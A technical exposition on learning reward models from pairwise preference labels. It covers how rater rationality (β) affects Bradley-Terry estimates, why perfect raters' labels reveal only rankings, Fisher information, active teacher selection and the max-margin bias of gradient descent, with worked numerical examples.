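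−Σ log(1 + exp(−β_k|Δ|)),

which increases with β_k for as long as β_k grows. No finite value is the best one, and the estimate goes to infinity. A computer program will print some large number anyway, but the number depends on when the program stops.

The labels still suggest a lower limit for β_k, but they set no upper limit. A rater with β = 3.5 would get all 100 such pairs right only 5% of the time, so β_k is probably higher than that.

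The normalisation spreads the divergence of a perfect rater's β to the other raters. Suppose two raters judge two outputs, and the first always picks the better one while the second picks it with log-odds of 0.5. Since the two β values must multiply to 1, raising the first to 10 forces the second down to 0.1, and the gap between the outputs' scores must then rise to 5 to keep the second rater's log-odds at 0.5. At 100, the second β is 0.01 and the gap is 50. If an ordinary rater's β were fixed at 1 instead, only the perfect rater's β would diverge. If every rater is perfectly consistent, the scores diverge too.

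Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. For their proofs, they restrict the scores and the log β_k to a compact set, so every value has finite upper and lower limits, and they assume that the true values lie strictly inside it. The likelihood always has a maximum on such a set, but if a judge never contradicts the ranking, the maximum lies on the edge and the estimate is whatever limit the researcher chose. A judge whose true β_k is finite eventually makes a mistake, so this stops happening with enough labels. The theorem does not cover a judge who really is infallible.

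The opposite extreme also causes problems. One of the 18 judges had an estimated β_k of almost zero, so its logarithm was approaching minus infinity. Xu and colleagues left this judge out because the confidence interval calculation had become unstable.

The mixture has no such problem with perfect raters, since q_k cannot exceed 1. In the example with a 90% chance for the better item, 100 labels with no contradictions give q_k = 0.98. But the mixture cannot represent this rater as more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry rater who never guesses.

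A deterministic judge can get a finite β_k. Xu and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature 0, a setting at which a language model always picks its most probable next word, so the judges would have repeated nearly every label if asked again. The judges' β_k estimates were still finite because each score belongs to a model, not to a single answer. A judge may prefer the weaker model's answer to some prompts, perhaps because that answer is better, and each such label conflicts with the overall ranking. An estimated β_k therefore measures how well a judge's labels fit the common ranking, not how often the judge would repeat a label.

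### Judges who are consistent and wrong

The choices of a judge who always prefers the longer answer fit a ranking perfectly, because length puts any set of answers in order. Qian and colleagues measure consistency by counting cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. By this measure, the judge who goes by length is more consistent than an accurate judge who finds some pairs difficult, because the accurate judge will produce a few cycles and the other will produce none.

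BT-σ's estimates of β_k closely track this kind of consistency. On SummEval, their Pearson correlation was 0.90 with the share of triples free of cycles and 0.72 with the judges' agreement with human ratings. On Topical-Chat, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight judges, and some correlation with consistency is expected because the cycles and the β_k come from the same labels. The results still suggest that the more consistent judges in these juries were usually also the better ones, though the method doesn't ensure this.

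A consistent judge can strongly influence the ranking. Suppose four judges prefer output C to output A in 73.1% of their labels, a fifth prefers A in 95.3%, and all five give the same number of labels. C wins 59.4% of all comparisons, so a standard Bradley-Terry model ranks it first. If each judge has a separate, positive competence parameter β_k, the model can match the labels of judges who agree with the ranking, but must treat the others as guessing.

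- If C ranks first, the fifth judge gets β_k = 0. Treating these labels as guesses lowers the log-likelihood by 0.50 for each label the judge gave.
- If A ranks first, the other four get β_k = 0. This costs 0.11 per label for each of them, or 0.44 in total.

The second loss is smaller, so maximum likelihood puts A first and discards four of the five judges. This result is right if the fifth judge is an expert among amateurs but wrong if A is merely longer and the fifth judge likes long answers, and the labels are identical in both cases.

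Qian and colleagues point out that a consistent minority can gain influence in this way. They regard a consistent but biased majority as a basic limit of any method without outside answers. If four of the five judges prefer longer answers 95% of the time, the ranking will follow length, and the one accurate judge will look like someone choosing at random.

Xu and colleagues describe β_k as strength relative to the ranking that the model has learned, not as a measure of correctness. Their model assumes that judges err independently once the scores and β_k are given, and they leave shared biases to future work. For now, they recommend panels drawn from several model families, though models trained on similar text and similar human preferences may still share many mistakes. To find out whether they do, a developer has to include some pairs whose better output is known from another source.

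### With only one rater

With a single rater and no known rewards, a developer can estimate β only by assuming something about the size of the reward gaps. One shortcut uses the entropy of the labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. For a pair with a gap of 1, a rater with β = 0.5 produces labels with an entropy of 0.96 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss, and a rater with β = 2.4 produces 0.41 bits. Low entropy can come from a high β or from large gaps, since the first rater would also produce 0.41 bits on a pair with a gap of 4.8. The method therefore works only if the gaps are about as large as the developer assumes.

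Maximising the likelihood over β requires a similar assumption. Agnihotri and colleagues place a normal prior on the true weights θ, which sets a unit for the reward. If the prior implies that reward gaps between outputs are usually about 1, and the rater's log-odds are usually about 2, then β is probably near 2. If the outputs in the dataset differ twice as much as the prior implies, the rater's real β is 1. More labels from the same rater would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the error.

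Knowledgeability is even harder to estimate. In the two-parameter model, λ describes how far raters' weights ϑ typically lie from the true weights θ, and each rater has only one ϑ for a given task. Even with unlimited labels, the developer can estimate only the product βϑ. Suppose the developer also knows β and finds that a rater gives accuracy and polish a weight of 2 each. If the true weights are also 2 and 2, the rater could have a very high λ. If they are 3 and 1, as in the earlier example, each weight is off by 1 and a λ of about 1 is more plausible. The labels are the same in both cases because they depend on ϑ, not θ.

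With so few features, knowing θ would help only a little. Two errors of size 1 are compatible with any λ from about 0.16 to 1.9 at the 95% level. A second task with known rewards would provide new errors from the same rater and narrow the range.

With several raters, the developer can estimate λ without knowing θ, by measuring how widely the raters' weights scatter around their average. The scatter reflects only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If half of the error variance is common to all raters and the true λ is 1, the estimate is 1.41. If all of it is common, the raters' weights coincide and the estimated λ is infinite, however far the weights are from θ.

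## The expert limit: what deterministic labels reveal and what they hide

A perfect rater has infinite λ, infinite β and no lapses. To see how the labels change on the way there, keep λ infinite and let β grow. The rater prefers output i to output j with probability

σ(βΔ) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

As β grows, the outcome depends on which output is better. If i is better, Δ is positive, so exp(−βΔ) shrinks to zero and the probability that the rater prefers i rises to 1. If i is worse, exp(−βΔ) grows without limit and the probability falls to 0. If the outputs are exactly equal, exp(0) = 1 whatever β is, and the probability stays at one half. In the limit, the S-shaped curve becomes a step at Δ = 0, and every label is deterministic except at exact ties.

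### Close pairs at high but finite β

At any finite β, the rater is still less than 95% reliable on pairs with a gap below about 2.94/β. The order of the limits therefore matters. The label for a fixed pair becomes certain as β grows, but at any fixed β the probability of a correct label falls toward 50% as the gap shrinks.

A developer can treat labels as deterministic only if β is large compared with the inverse of the smallest reward gap in the dataset. Suppose 1,000 outputs have rewards spaced evenly from 0 to 10. Two outputs picked at random differ by 3.3 on average, and a rater with β = 0.9 is about 95% reliable at that gap. Neighbouring outputs differ by only about 0.01, so a rater needs a β of about 294 to be equally reliable on them.

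The number of labels also matters. At a gap of 1, a rater with β = 10 errs about once in 22,000 labels. A hundred labels will almost certainly look like a perfect rater's. Ten million would contain about 450 errors, and a developer who knows β could use their frequency to estimate the gap to within about half a percent. A rater with infinite β makes no errors, however many labels the developer collects.

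### The loss and the posterior in the limit

For one label, let Δ be the chosen output's reward minus the rejected output's. The loss is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which grows with β whenever Δ is negative. Dividing by β keeps it finite without moving its minimum:

log(1 + exp(−βΔ))/β → max(0, −Δ).

1. If Δ is zero or positive, the logarithm lies between 0 and log 2, so dividing it by β gives a number that tends to 0.
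2. If Δ is negative, the logarithm equals β|Δ| + log(1 + exp(−β|Δ|)). Dividing by β gives |Δ| plus a term that tends to 0.
3. In both cases the scaled loss exceeds its limit by at most log(2)/β, or 0.69/β.

In the limit, the loss is zero for a pair in the right order, whether the chosen output's reward is higher by 0.1 or by 100. For a pair in the wrong order, the loss equals the gap between the two rewards. The loss is also zero when every output has the same reward, so minimising this loss alone need not produce a ranking.

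A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed labels under that function. With infinite β and no exact ties, the probability of the labels is 1 if the reward function agrees with every label and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the reward functions that agree with every label, rescaled to sum to 1.

Three outputs, A, B and C, have true rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the learner starts with an independent standard normal prior on each reward. All six orders are equally likely at first. The expert's label "B over A" leaves three of them, and "C over B" leaves one. Asking the expert to compare A and C, or to repeat a comparison, adds no information because the answer is already known. The expected rewards are now −0.85, 0 and 0.85. The expected gaps are equal, although the true gap between B and C is twice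 the gap between A and B, because all the learner's information about their sizes comes from the prior.

A single wrong label can ruin this kind of inference. If the rater mistakenly marks A over C, the three labels form a cycle, no reward function satisfies them all, and the posterior is zero everywhere. A wrong label that doesn't contradict the others is harder to notice, but it still removes the true reward function from the consistent set, and no later label can restore it.

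If the learner assumes a large finite β instead of an infinite one, contradictory labels no longer rule out every reward function, but the estimated reward gaps are distorted. Suppose the rater chooses C over A in 99 of 100 labels and the other label is a slip. A learner that assumes β = 10 fits a gap of log(99)/10, or 0.46, when the true gap is 3. Adding a lapse rate ε works better. With ε = 0.05, each label multiplies a reward function's weight by 0.95 if they agree and by 0.05 if they don't, so one slip cannot rule out any reward function. Repeated labels then become useful again, provided the slips are independent.

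### Different rewards with the same labels

Deterministic labels reveal only the order of the rewards. If g is a strictly increasing function, such as the cube or the exponential, then g(r_i) is greater than g(r_j) exactly when r_i is greater than r_j, so a perfect rater gives the same labels under the rewards g(r) as under r. Conversely, if two sets of rewards rank a finite list of outputs identically, matching their rewards in order, from lowest to highest, defines an increasing function from one set to the other. A perfect rater's labels therefore determine the rewards only up to an increasing transformation. With unlimited labels from a rater whose β is finite and known, only a constant shift would remain unknown.

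The expert rater gives the same labels whether A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 10 or rewards of 0, 9 and 10. But an even gamble between A and C has an expected reward of 5, which is better than B in the first case and worse in the second.

Choices like this arise with language models because they sample their outputs at random. One policy might always write a safe, mediocre answer, while another writes an excellent answer half the time and a useless one the other half. A developer who knows only the ranking of the three answers cannot tell which policy has the higher average reward. Sun and colleagues point out, however, that picking the best of several finished outputs requires only their order. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same one.

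Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which output won can find the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The example with three outputs suggests a proof. Suppose the available models are "always B" and "A or C with equal probability". The algorithm receives the same labels under both sets of rewards, so it makes the same choice, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

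The problem also arises between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum describe one model that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another that improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is far less valuable overall. They followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run to show that training makes such trade-offs. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

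Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes deterministic labels, but they extend the criticism to noisy ones. Raters will almost always reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the two choice frequencies look alike. This objection is convincing for wide gaps. At β = 1, a gap of 10 produces one error in 22,000 and a gap of 100 produces one in 10^43, and no real dataset could distinguish them. They also argue that most datasets have a single label per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. But a reward model can pool labels from many pairs with similar features, so it doesn't need repeated labels for each pair.

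### How noise adds information

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown about a reward even with unlimited data. It studies multi-step tasks in which each step earns a reward and the rater compares sequences of steps by total reward, with later rewards discounted.

If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known, finite β, comparisons of all possible sequences determine the reward of every step that can occur. They also fix the zero point, because the rater compares sequences of different lengths, including an empty one with a total reward of zero. If the comparisons are noiseless, multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes a label. In some tasks, the labels also stay the same under any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero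 at zero. Skalse and colleagues note that noisy comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones.

In other tasks, comparing total rewards recovers some of the missing information. Suppose a conversation has two turns whose rewards add up. "B, then B" is worth 2 if B is worth 1 and 18 if B is worth 9, while "C, then A" is worth 10 in both cases. A perfect rater's choice between the two conversations therefore shows whether B is above or below the midpoint between A and C.

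For a fixed task, most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examine are enough to find an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they give only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough when actions have random consequences.

The advantage of noisy labels depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If a rater with infinite β slips and picks the worse output in 5% of pairs, regardless of the gap between the outputs, the errors contain no information about the gap's size. Errors help only if their frequency changes with the gap and the developer knows how it changes. If the true curve is the matched normal one, a developer who assumes the logistic curve will estimate a gap of 6 as about 8.5.

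### When a perfect rater's labels are enough

One exception is a reward that is linear in known features, as in the model of Agnihotri and colleagues. An expert's label then gives the sign of ⟨φ_i − φ_j, θ⟩, where θ is the vector of true weights. Each label rules out half of all directions in which θ could point, and varied comparisons narrow down the rest.

Suppose a reward for essays gives accuracy a weight of 3 and polish a weight of 1. An expert prefers an extra 0.3 of accuracy to an extra 0.8 of polish, because the accuracy adds 0.9 to the reward and the polish adds 0.8. But the expert prefers an extra 0.8 of polish to an extra 0.25 of accuracy, which adds 0.75. From these two labels, the developer can infer that accuracy has between 2.67 and 3.2 times the weight of polish. Labels on closer trade-offs would narrow the range.

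Suppose the feature differences point in every direction equally often. Candidate weights at an angle of α degrees from θ then rank a fraction α/180 of the pairs differently from the expert, so they match all n labels with probability (1 − α/180)^n. Equal weights on accuracy and polish are 26.6 degrees from θ and have a 4% chance of matching every one of 20 labels. For a 95% chance of ruling out a particular set of weights one degree from θ, we need about 540 labels.

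Unlimited labels of this kind determine the direction of θ but not its length, since doubling every weight changes no label. The direction is enough to calculate the ratio of any two gaps, so the developer can now decide whether B beats the even gamble. The earlier argument about increasing transformations doesn't apply here, because the assumption that the reward is linear in the features rules out transformations such as cubing it, and so supplies information that the labels lack.

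The comparisons also have to be varied. Any reward is linear if each output has its own feature, equal to 1 for that output and 0 for all others. But the feature difference between two outputs is then 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 everywhere else, so the labels again determine only the order of the outputs.

Comparisons between gambles are another exception. The developer can ask an expert to choose between B and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If the expert judges gambles by their expected reward, they switch from B to the gamble when p rises above (r_B − r_A)/(r_C − r_A). If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the expert takes the gamble at p = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 but prefers B at 0.0625. After these four labels, the developer knows that B lies between 6.25% and 12.5% of the way from A to C, and each further label can halve the range.

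Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of such choices determines the sequences' totals up to a shift and a positive factor. The method relies on raters who judge gambles by their average, but many people give extra weight to losses or avoid risk. Laidlaw (2021), *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and finds that more uncertain decisions make their preferences easier to identify. The analysis also covers people who decide suboptimally.

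A developer can also ask labelers how much better one answer is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much a labeler would pay to replace one answer with another. Labelers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one comparison with a high value, the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message, while in one with a low value, both answers were accurate and differed mainly in formality and detail.

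A model trained on the amounts labelers said they would pay predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on ordinary labels. This supports the claim that the amounts contain information beyond the order, but the test favors the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted. The reward scale learned from ordinary labels is also arbitrary, so some of the second model's error could come from a mismatch of units. The amounts were also hypothetical, since the labelers did not spend any money.

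### How much one label tells about the gap

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If one label from a rater with known β has information I about the gap Δ, then n independent labels of the same pair give an estimate with a standard error of about 1/√(nI) when n is large.

1. The probability of choosing the first output is P = σ(βΔ). Its derivative with respect to Δ is βP(1 − P).
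2. For an outcome with two possible values, the Fisher information is the squared derivative divided by P(1 − P).
3. Therefore I = β²P(1 − P) = β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)).

The table uses a gap of 1. The last column gives the number of labels for a standard error of 0.1.

| Deliberateness β | Information about the gap | Chance that a label has the wrong sign | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 38% | 1,700 |
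| 1 | 0.197 | 27% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.439 | 8% | 230 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.7% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

As a rater becomes more deliberate, their labels show the sign of the gap more reliably, but the information about its size rises and then falls. To find the peak, let x = βΔ, so that the information equals x²σ(x)(1 − σ(x))/Δ². Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x·tanh(x/2) = 2, so x ≈ 2.4. The best rater for measuring the size of a gap is therefore right about 92% of the time. This requires β = 0.8 for a gap of 3 and β = 24 for a gap of 0.1.

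The last row of the table is optimistic. A rater with β = 10 makes about one error in 22,000 labels on average, and has a 37% chance of making none, in which case the estimated gap is infinite.

If we hold β fixed instead, the information is highest at a gap of zero, where it equals β²/4. Stanford's lecture slides and *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which pairs to label, both note that lopsided pairs contribute little.

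Increasing β concentrates the information on close pairs. At a gap of zero, a label has an information of 25 when β = 10, compared with 0.25 when β = 1. The rater with β = 10 is more informative up to a gap of about 0.6. Integrated over all gaps, the information equals β, so it grows without limit as β does, but in the limit it all lies at a gap of zero.

### When a less rational rater teaches more

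A developer cannot pick the best β for a pair in advance, because it depends on the unknown reward gap. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose raters based on its current beliefs. Each rater, or teacher, has a known β, and all share the same reward, which is linear in known features. Before each question, the algorithm calculates how accurate its beliefs would be after each possible answer from each teacher, then asks the teacher whose answer should, on average, leave those beliefs most accurate.

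Barnett and colleagues first consider a learner whose belief about a weight follows a normal distribution. If the belief is centred on zero, the learner doesn't know which output is better, and the most rational teacher, who has the highest β, is the most informative. This teacher is also best when the belief is very broad, because one reliable answer rules out many possibilities. If the belief is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, a teacher with a β of around 1 can be more useful than a more rational one.

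Two cases show why. Suppose the learner knows the gap is either +1 or −1. A perfect rater settles the question with one label. Each label from a rater with β = 1 multiplies the odds that the chosen output is better by e, so the learner needs one output to lead by five labels to be 99% sure, which takes about 11 labels on average. Now suppose the gap is either 1 or 3. The perfect rater chooses the same output in both cases. The rater with β = 1 would get about 27 of 100 labels wrong if the gap is 1 and about 5 if it is 3.

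Barnett and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations. Restaurants differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly, and 21 teachers had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. The learner received answers to 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with new feature weights. Choosing teachers by expected accuracy gave better estimates of the weights than always using the most rational teacher, choosing at random, or always using the teacher with β = 1. The best β fell as the learner's estimates became more certain, because the learner first needed information about which restaurant was better and then about how much better it was.

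The design favors less rational teachers. Weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so the reward gaps had a standard deviation of about 30. Even a teacher with β = 1 would hardly ever make a mistake on most pairs. The researchers also measured the error in the weights, which includes error in the length of the weight vector. A developer who cares only about the ranking would have less reason to ask the less rational teachers.

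The algorithm also requires every β in advance, and the simulated teachers erred exactly as the formula predicts. Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge to the true weights if the β values are positive and finite. The proof fails at infinite β because two lists of weights that give every gap the same sign then predict identical labels. A follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), also considers how much each teacher costs.

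Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Human irrationality* for robots that learn from people's actions. In one of their proofs, a person chooses between an action worth θ and an action worth nothing, where θ is a whole number from 1 to some maximum. A rational person always takes the first action, so the robot learns nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability σ(βθ), which is different for every θ. With 64 possible values, the rational person's behavior contains 0 bits of information about θ and the Boltzmann-rational person's contains 6.

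This counts the information in the exact choice probability, which a robot could learn only by watching indefinitely. A single choice contains at most 1 bit and usually much less. At β = 1, the person takes the worthless action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10, so distinguishing these values would take tens of thousands of observations.

Knowing θ makes no difference as long as the first action is always best, but Chan and colleagues show that it can matter when circumstances change. Suppose the robot must choose between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 or more but not if it is 1 or 2. The rational person's earlier choices don't help the robot decide.

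Chan and colleagues also simulated systematic biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, in small random tasks. With enough data and the right model of the person, the robot could estimate the reward better from seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at some setting, than from rational behavior. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half of the available information, while one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none, because that driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward was.

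The benefit depends on having a suitable model. When the robot treated biased people as merely noisy, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. In many of the simulations, the robot did better as long as it knew the kind of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

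### Perfect raters with different tastes

When users have different tastes and each knows their own perfectly, deterministic labels can also favor the output with the lower average value, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Suppose 60% of users value output A at 0.5 and output B at 0.4, while the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, 0.64 against 0.34, but A wins 60% of the votes if every user labels the pair deterministically.

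Noise can reverse this result. At β = 1, users with a slight preference for A choose it 52% of the time, while those with a strong preference for B choose B 71% of the time, so B wins 57% of the votes. At β = 20, B's share falls to 47%.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss can get. They define distortion as the highest achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. Values lie between 0 and 1, and each user labels one pair. Even with unlimited users, every method has a distortion of at least

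(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 1.44 at β = 2.4 and 5.0 at β = 10. For very small β it approaches 1, meaning no unavoidable loss, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero and each output's share of the votes depends almost entirely on the average gap. As β increases, the curve flattens at both ends, and strong preferences count for less than in proportion to their size. However, small values of β put the shares so close to one half that it takes many more labels to tell which output is ahead.

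Classic results on voting show that if users are perfectly deterministic, the worst-case distortion must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of outputs. The distortion is smaller when users roughly agree or have preferences of about equal strength.

### Ranking with an expert

For ranking, a higher β is always an advantage. Ten outputs can be ordered in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. In the worst case, each label leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible, so a method that always finds the right order may need at least 22 labels (log2(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8). With a sorting method called merge insertion, the expert labels at most 22 of the 45 possible pairs, and the rest follow by transitivity. Finding only the best output takes nine labels, because each of the other nine has to lose at least once.

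A noisy rater must give many more labels. If the outputs are spaced one unit apart and β = 1, a developer who collects labels until one output leads by five will need about 11 for each neighbouring pair, or nearly 100 for all nine pairs.

For long lists, the number of labels needed grows roughly as N log N, where N is the number of outputs. Sun and colleagues cite the same growth rate as a lower bound for estimating Bradley-Terry scores from random comparisons. They mention a Chatbot Arena dataset with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. If those models had a fixed ranking, recovering it from a perfect judge's labels would take at least 731 comparisons in the worst case. No judge could label them that consistently, because which model writes the better answer depends on the prompt.

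Datasets for reward models are at the other extreme. Sun and colleagues point out that each output typically appears in only one comparison, so N outputs have N/2 labels. With ten outputs, even five labels from a perfect rater leave 113,400 possible orders. The reward model must infer the rest of the order from features the outputs share.

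## Fitting reward models and policies to deterministic labels

An expert's labels show which output is better but not by how much. A developer who trains a reward model on them usually keeps β at 1, which assumes a rater who sometimes picks the worse output. If the labels contain no contradictions, the model can fit them closely only with very wide gaps between scores, and widening the gaps further always makes the labels more probable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that a noisy preference model can fit noiseless labels this way, by scaling up the reward. The scores end up in the right order, but the labels don't limit how far apart they are.

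### When a finite fit exists

Ernst Zermelo, and later Lester Ford in 1957, worked out when the maximum-likelihood scores are finite. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give the condition that however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the item it beat. A finite fit exists if we can travel from any item to any other by following the arrows.

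The reasoning runs in both directions.

1. Suppose no item in the lower group has ever beaten one in the upper group. Adding a number c to every score in the upper group leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every label between the groups more probable. The likelihood rises with c forever, so no finite scores are best. (If nobody compared the two groups, c has no effect and the labels leave it undetermined.)
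2. Suppose no such division exists. For any items i and j, a chain of wins then leads from j to i. If the score of i rises far above that of j, at least one winner in the chain must lie far below the item it beat, and the loss on that label grows without limit. The total loss therefore has its minimum at finite scores.

Labels from an expert who never calls a tie always violate the condition, because no output has beaten the best one. The condition also fails at every other split of the expert's ranking, because no output below the split has beaten one above it.

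Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, distinguish three cases. Under complete separation, some ranking agrees with every label, as it does with an expert's labels, and the fitted probability of each observed label is 1. Under overlap, Ford's condition holds and all scores are finite. Under quasi-complete separation, some score gaps are finite and others are infinite.

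Suppose a rater labels each pair of the outputs A, B and C 100 times, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. If the rater's only mistake is choosing A over B once, the fitted gap between A and B is log(99), or 4.6, and C is infinitely far above both. If the only mistake is choosing A over C once, the observed preferences form a loop (A over C, C over B, B over A), so every fitted gap is finite. That one mistake in 300 labels makes the fitted gaps 4.6 between A and B and 4.6 between B and C, although the true gaps are 1 and 2.

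Butler and Whelan recommend checking for infinite estimates before fitting, which a computer can do by following the arrows.

Noisy raters eventually satisfy the condition, but it can take a long time. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound for n items with at least L labels on each compared pair. If κ is the largest strength divided by the smallest, every compared pair has a win in each direction with probability at least

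1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L.

For A, B and C, κ is exp(3β). The bound guarantees a 95% chance of a finite fit after 99 labels per pair at β = 1, about 6,400 at β = 2.4 and about 50 trillion at β = 10. Fewer labels may be enough, because Ford's condition doesn't require an upset in every pair. Bong and Rinaldo use the Fisher information to derive a condition that covers any choice of pairs. It also becomes harder to meet as the gaps widen, because lopsided comparisons contribute little information.

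### The number of labels sets the gap

A prior keeps the scores finite. Take two outputs, a standard normal prior on the gap Δ, and n labels that all favor the first output. The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

−n·log(1 + exp(−Δ)) − Δ²/2.

Setting its derivative to zero gives nσ(−Δ) = Δ. The left side is the total gradient from the labels, and the right side is the opposing gradient from the prior. The table shows the solution for this prior and for one with a standard deviation of 2.

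| Unanimous labels | Most probable gap, standard normal prior | Most probable gap, prior twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 4.48 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 6.43 |

The true gap does not appear in the equation, so with a perfect rater the table is the same whether the outputs differ by 0.01 or by 100. The fitted gap depends on the number of labels and the choice of prior. If a developer sends each difficult pair to ten experts and each easy pair to one, the fitted gap is 1.63 for the difficult pairs and 0.40 for the easy ones, even though the easy pairs have the larger true gap.

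A learner that correctly assumed a perfect rater would not make this mistake. Its posterior after one or more labels would be the positive half of the normal curve, with a mean of 0.80.

### Noisy labels that look deterministic

The problem also arises with non-expert raters. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that if people prefer one output 80% of the time, a few labels can easily be unanimous. Three labels all agree with probability 52%, and ten with probability 11%. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that datasets commonly hold only one comparison per prompt, which makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the preference is certain.

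If each output also appears in only one comparison, no chain of wins leads back from a loser to a winner, so Ford's condition fails in every pair, however noisy the rater. A reward model scores outputs by features they share, which can still prevent it from fitting every label, but a model with enough features can fit any set of labels. For each pair k, let x_k be the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one. If these difference vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector θ gives every pair a gap of 1 in favor of the chosen output, and multiplying θ by 100 gives every pair a gap of 100. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses a similar argument to show that data with far more dimensions than examples are almost always separable.

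At β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, about 27% of labels are wrong. A flexible network trained for long enough will fit those labels as confidently as the correct ones, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the rater was deterministic. Training usually makes only one pass through the labels, which limits how closely the network can fit them.

### The maximum-margin direction

When the scores grow without limit, gradient descent still leads to particular ratios between them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what these ratios are for predictors that are linear in fixed features. A reward r = ⟨φ, θ⟩ fits their setting exactly, with the difference vectors x_k as the data.

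1. Once all the gaps are wide, pair k pushes on the weights with a strength of about exp(−⟨x_k, θ⟩).
2. A pair with a gap of 5 then pushes about 2.7 times as hard as a pair with a gap of 6. If θ doubles in length, the gaps become 10 and 12 and the ratio rises to 7.4.
3. As θ grows, only the pairs with the narrowest gaps still matter. They turn θ toward the direction in which the narrowest gap is as wide as possible for a given length of θ.

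This is the maximum-margin direction, which support vector machines also find. After t steps the weights are θ̂·log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. Here θ̂ is the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The theorem holds for any starting point, but it requires separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail (such as the Bradley-Terry loss) and a small fixed step size.

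Suppose each output has its own score and an expert has ranked them all. The shortest solution then puts neighbouring outputs 1 apart. A, B and C get scores proportional to −1, 0 and 1, so the learned gaps are equal even though the true gaps are not. The learned reward is the output's rank multiplied by a number that grows with training time.

With shared features, the learned weights depend on which pairs the expert saw. Suppose the true weights are 3 for accuracy and 1 for polish, and the only label favors an output that is 0.6 higher on accuracy and 0.8 lower on polish. The maximum-margin weights are then 0.6 and −0.8, so the model penalizes polish. Suppose instead that the expert labels two closely matched pairs, preferring an extra 0.3 of accuracy to an extra 0.8 of polish, but preferring the polish to an extra 0.25 of accuracy. The learned weights then have a ratio of 2.91, close to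 the true ratio of 3. However, both pairs get the same fitted reward gap, while their true gaps are 0.1 and 0.05.

Soudry and colleagues show that the direction converges slowly. For almost every dataset, its distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so it takes a million steps to halve the distance reached after 1,000. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t. Training can therefore keep improving the predictor long after it has fitted every label.

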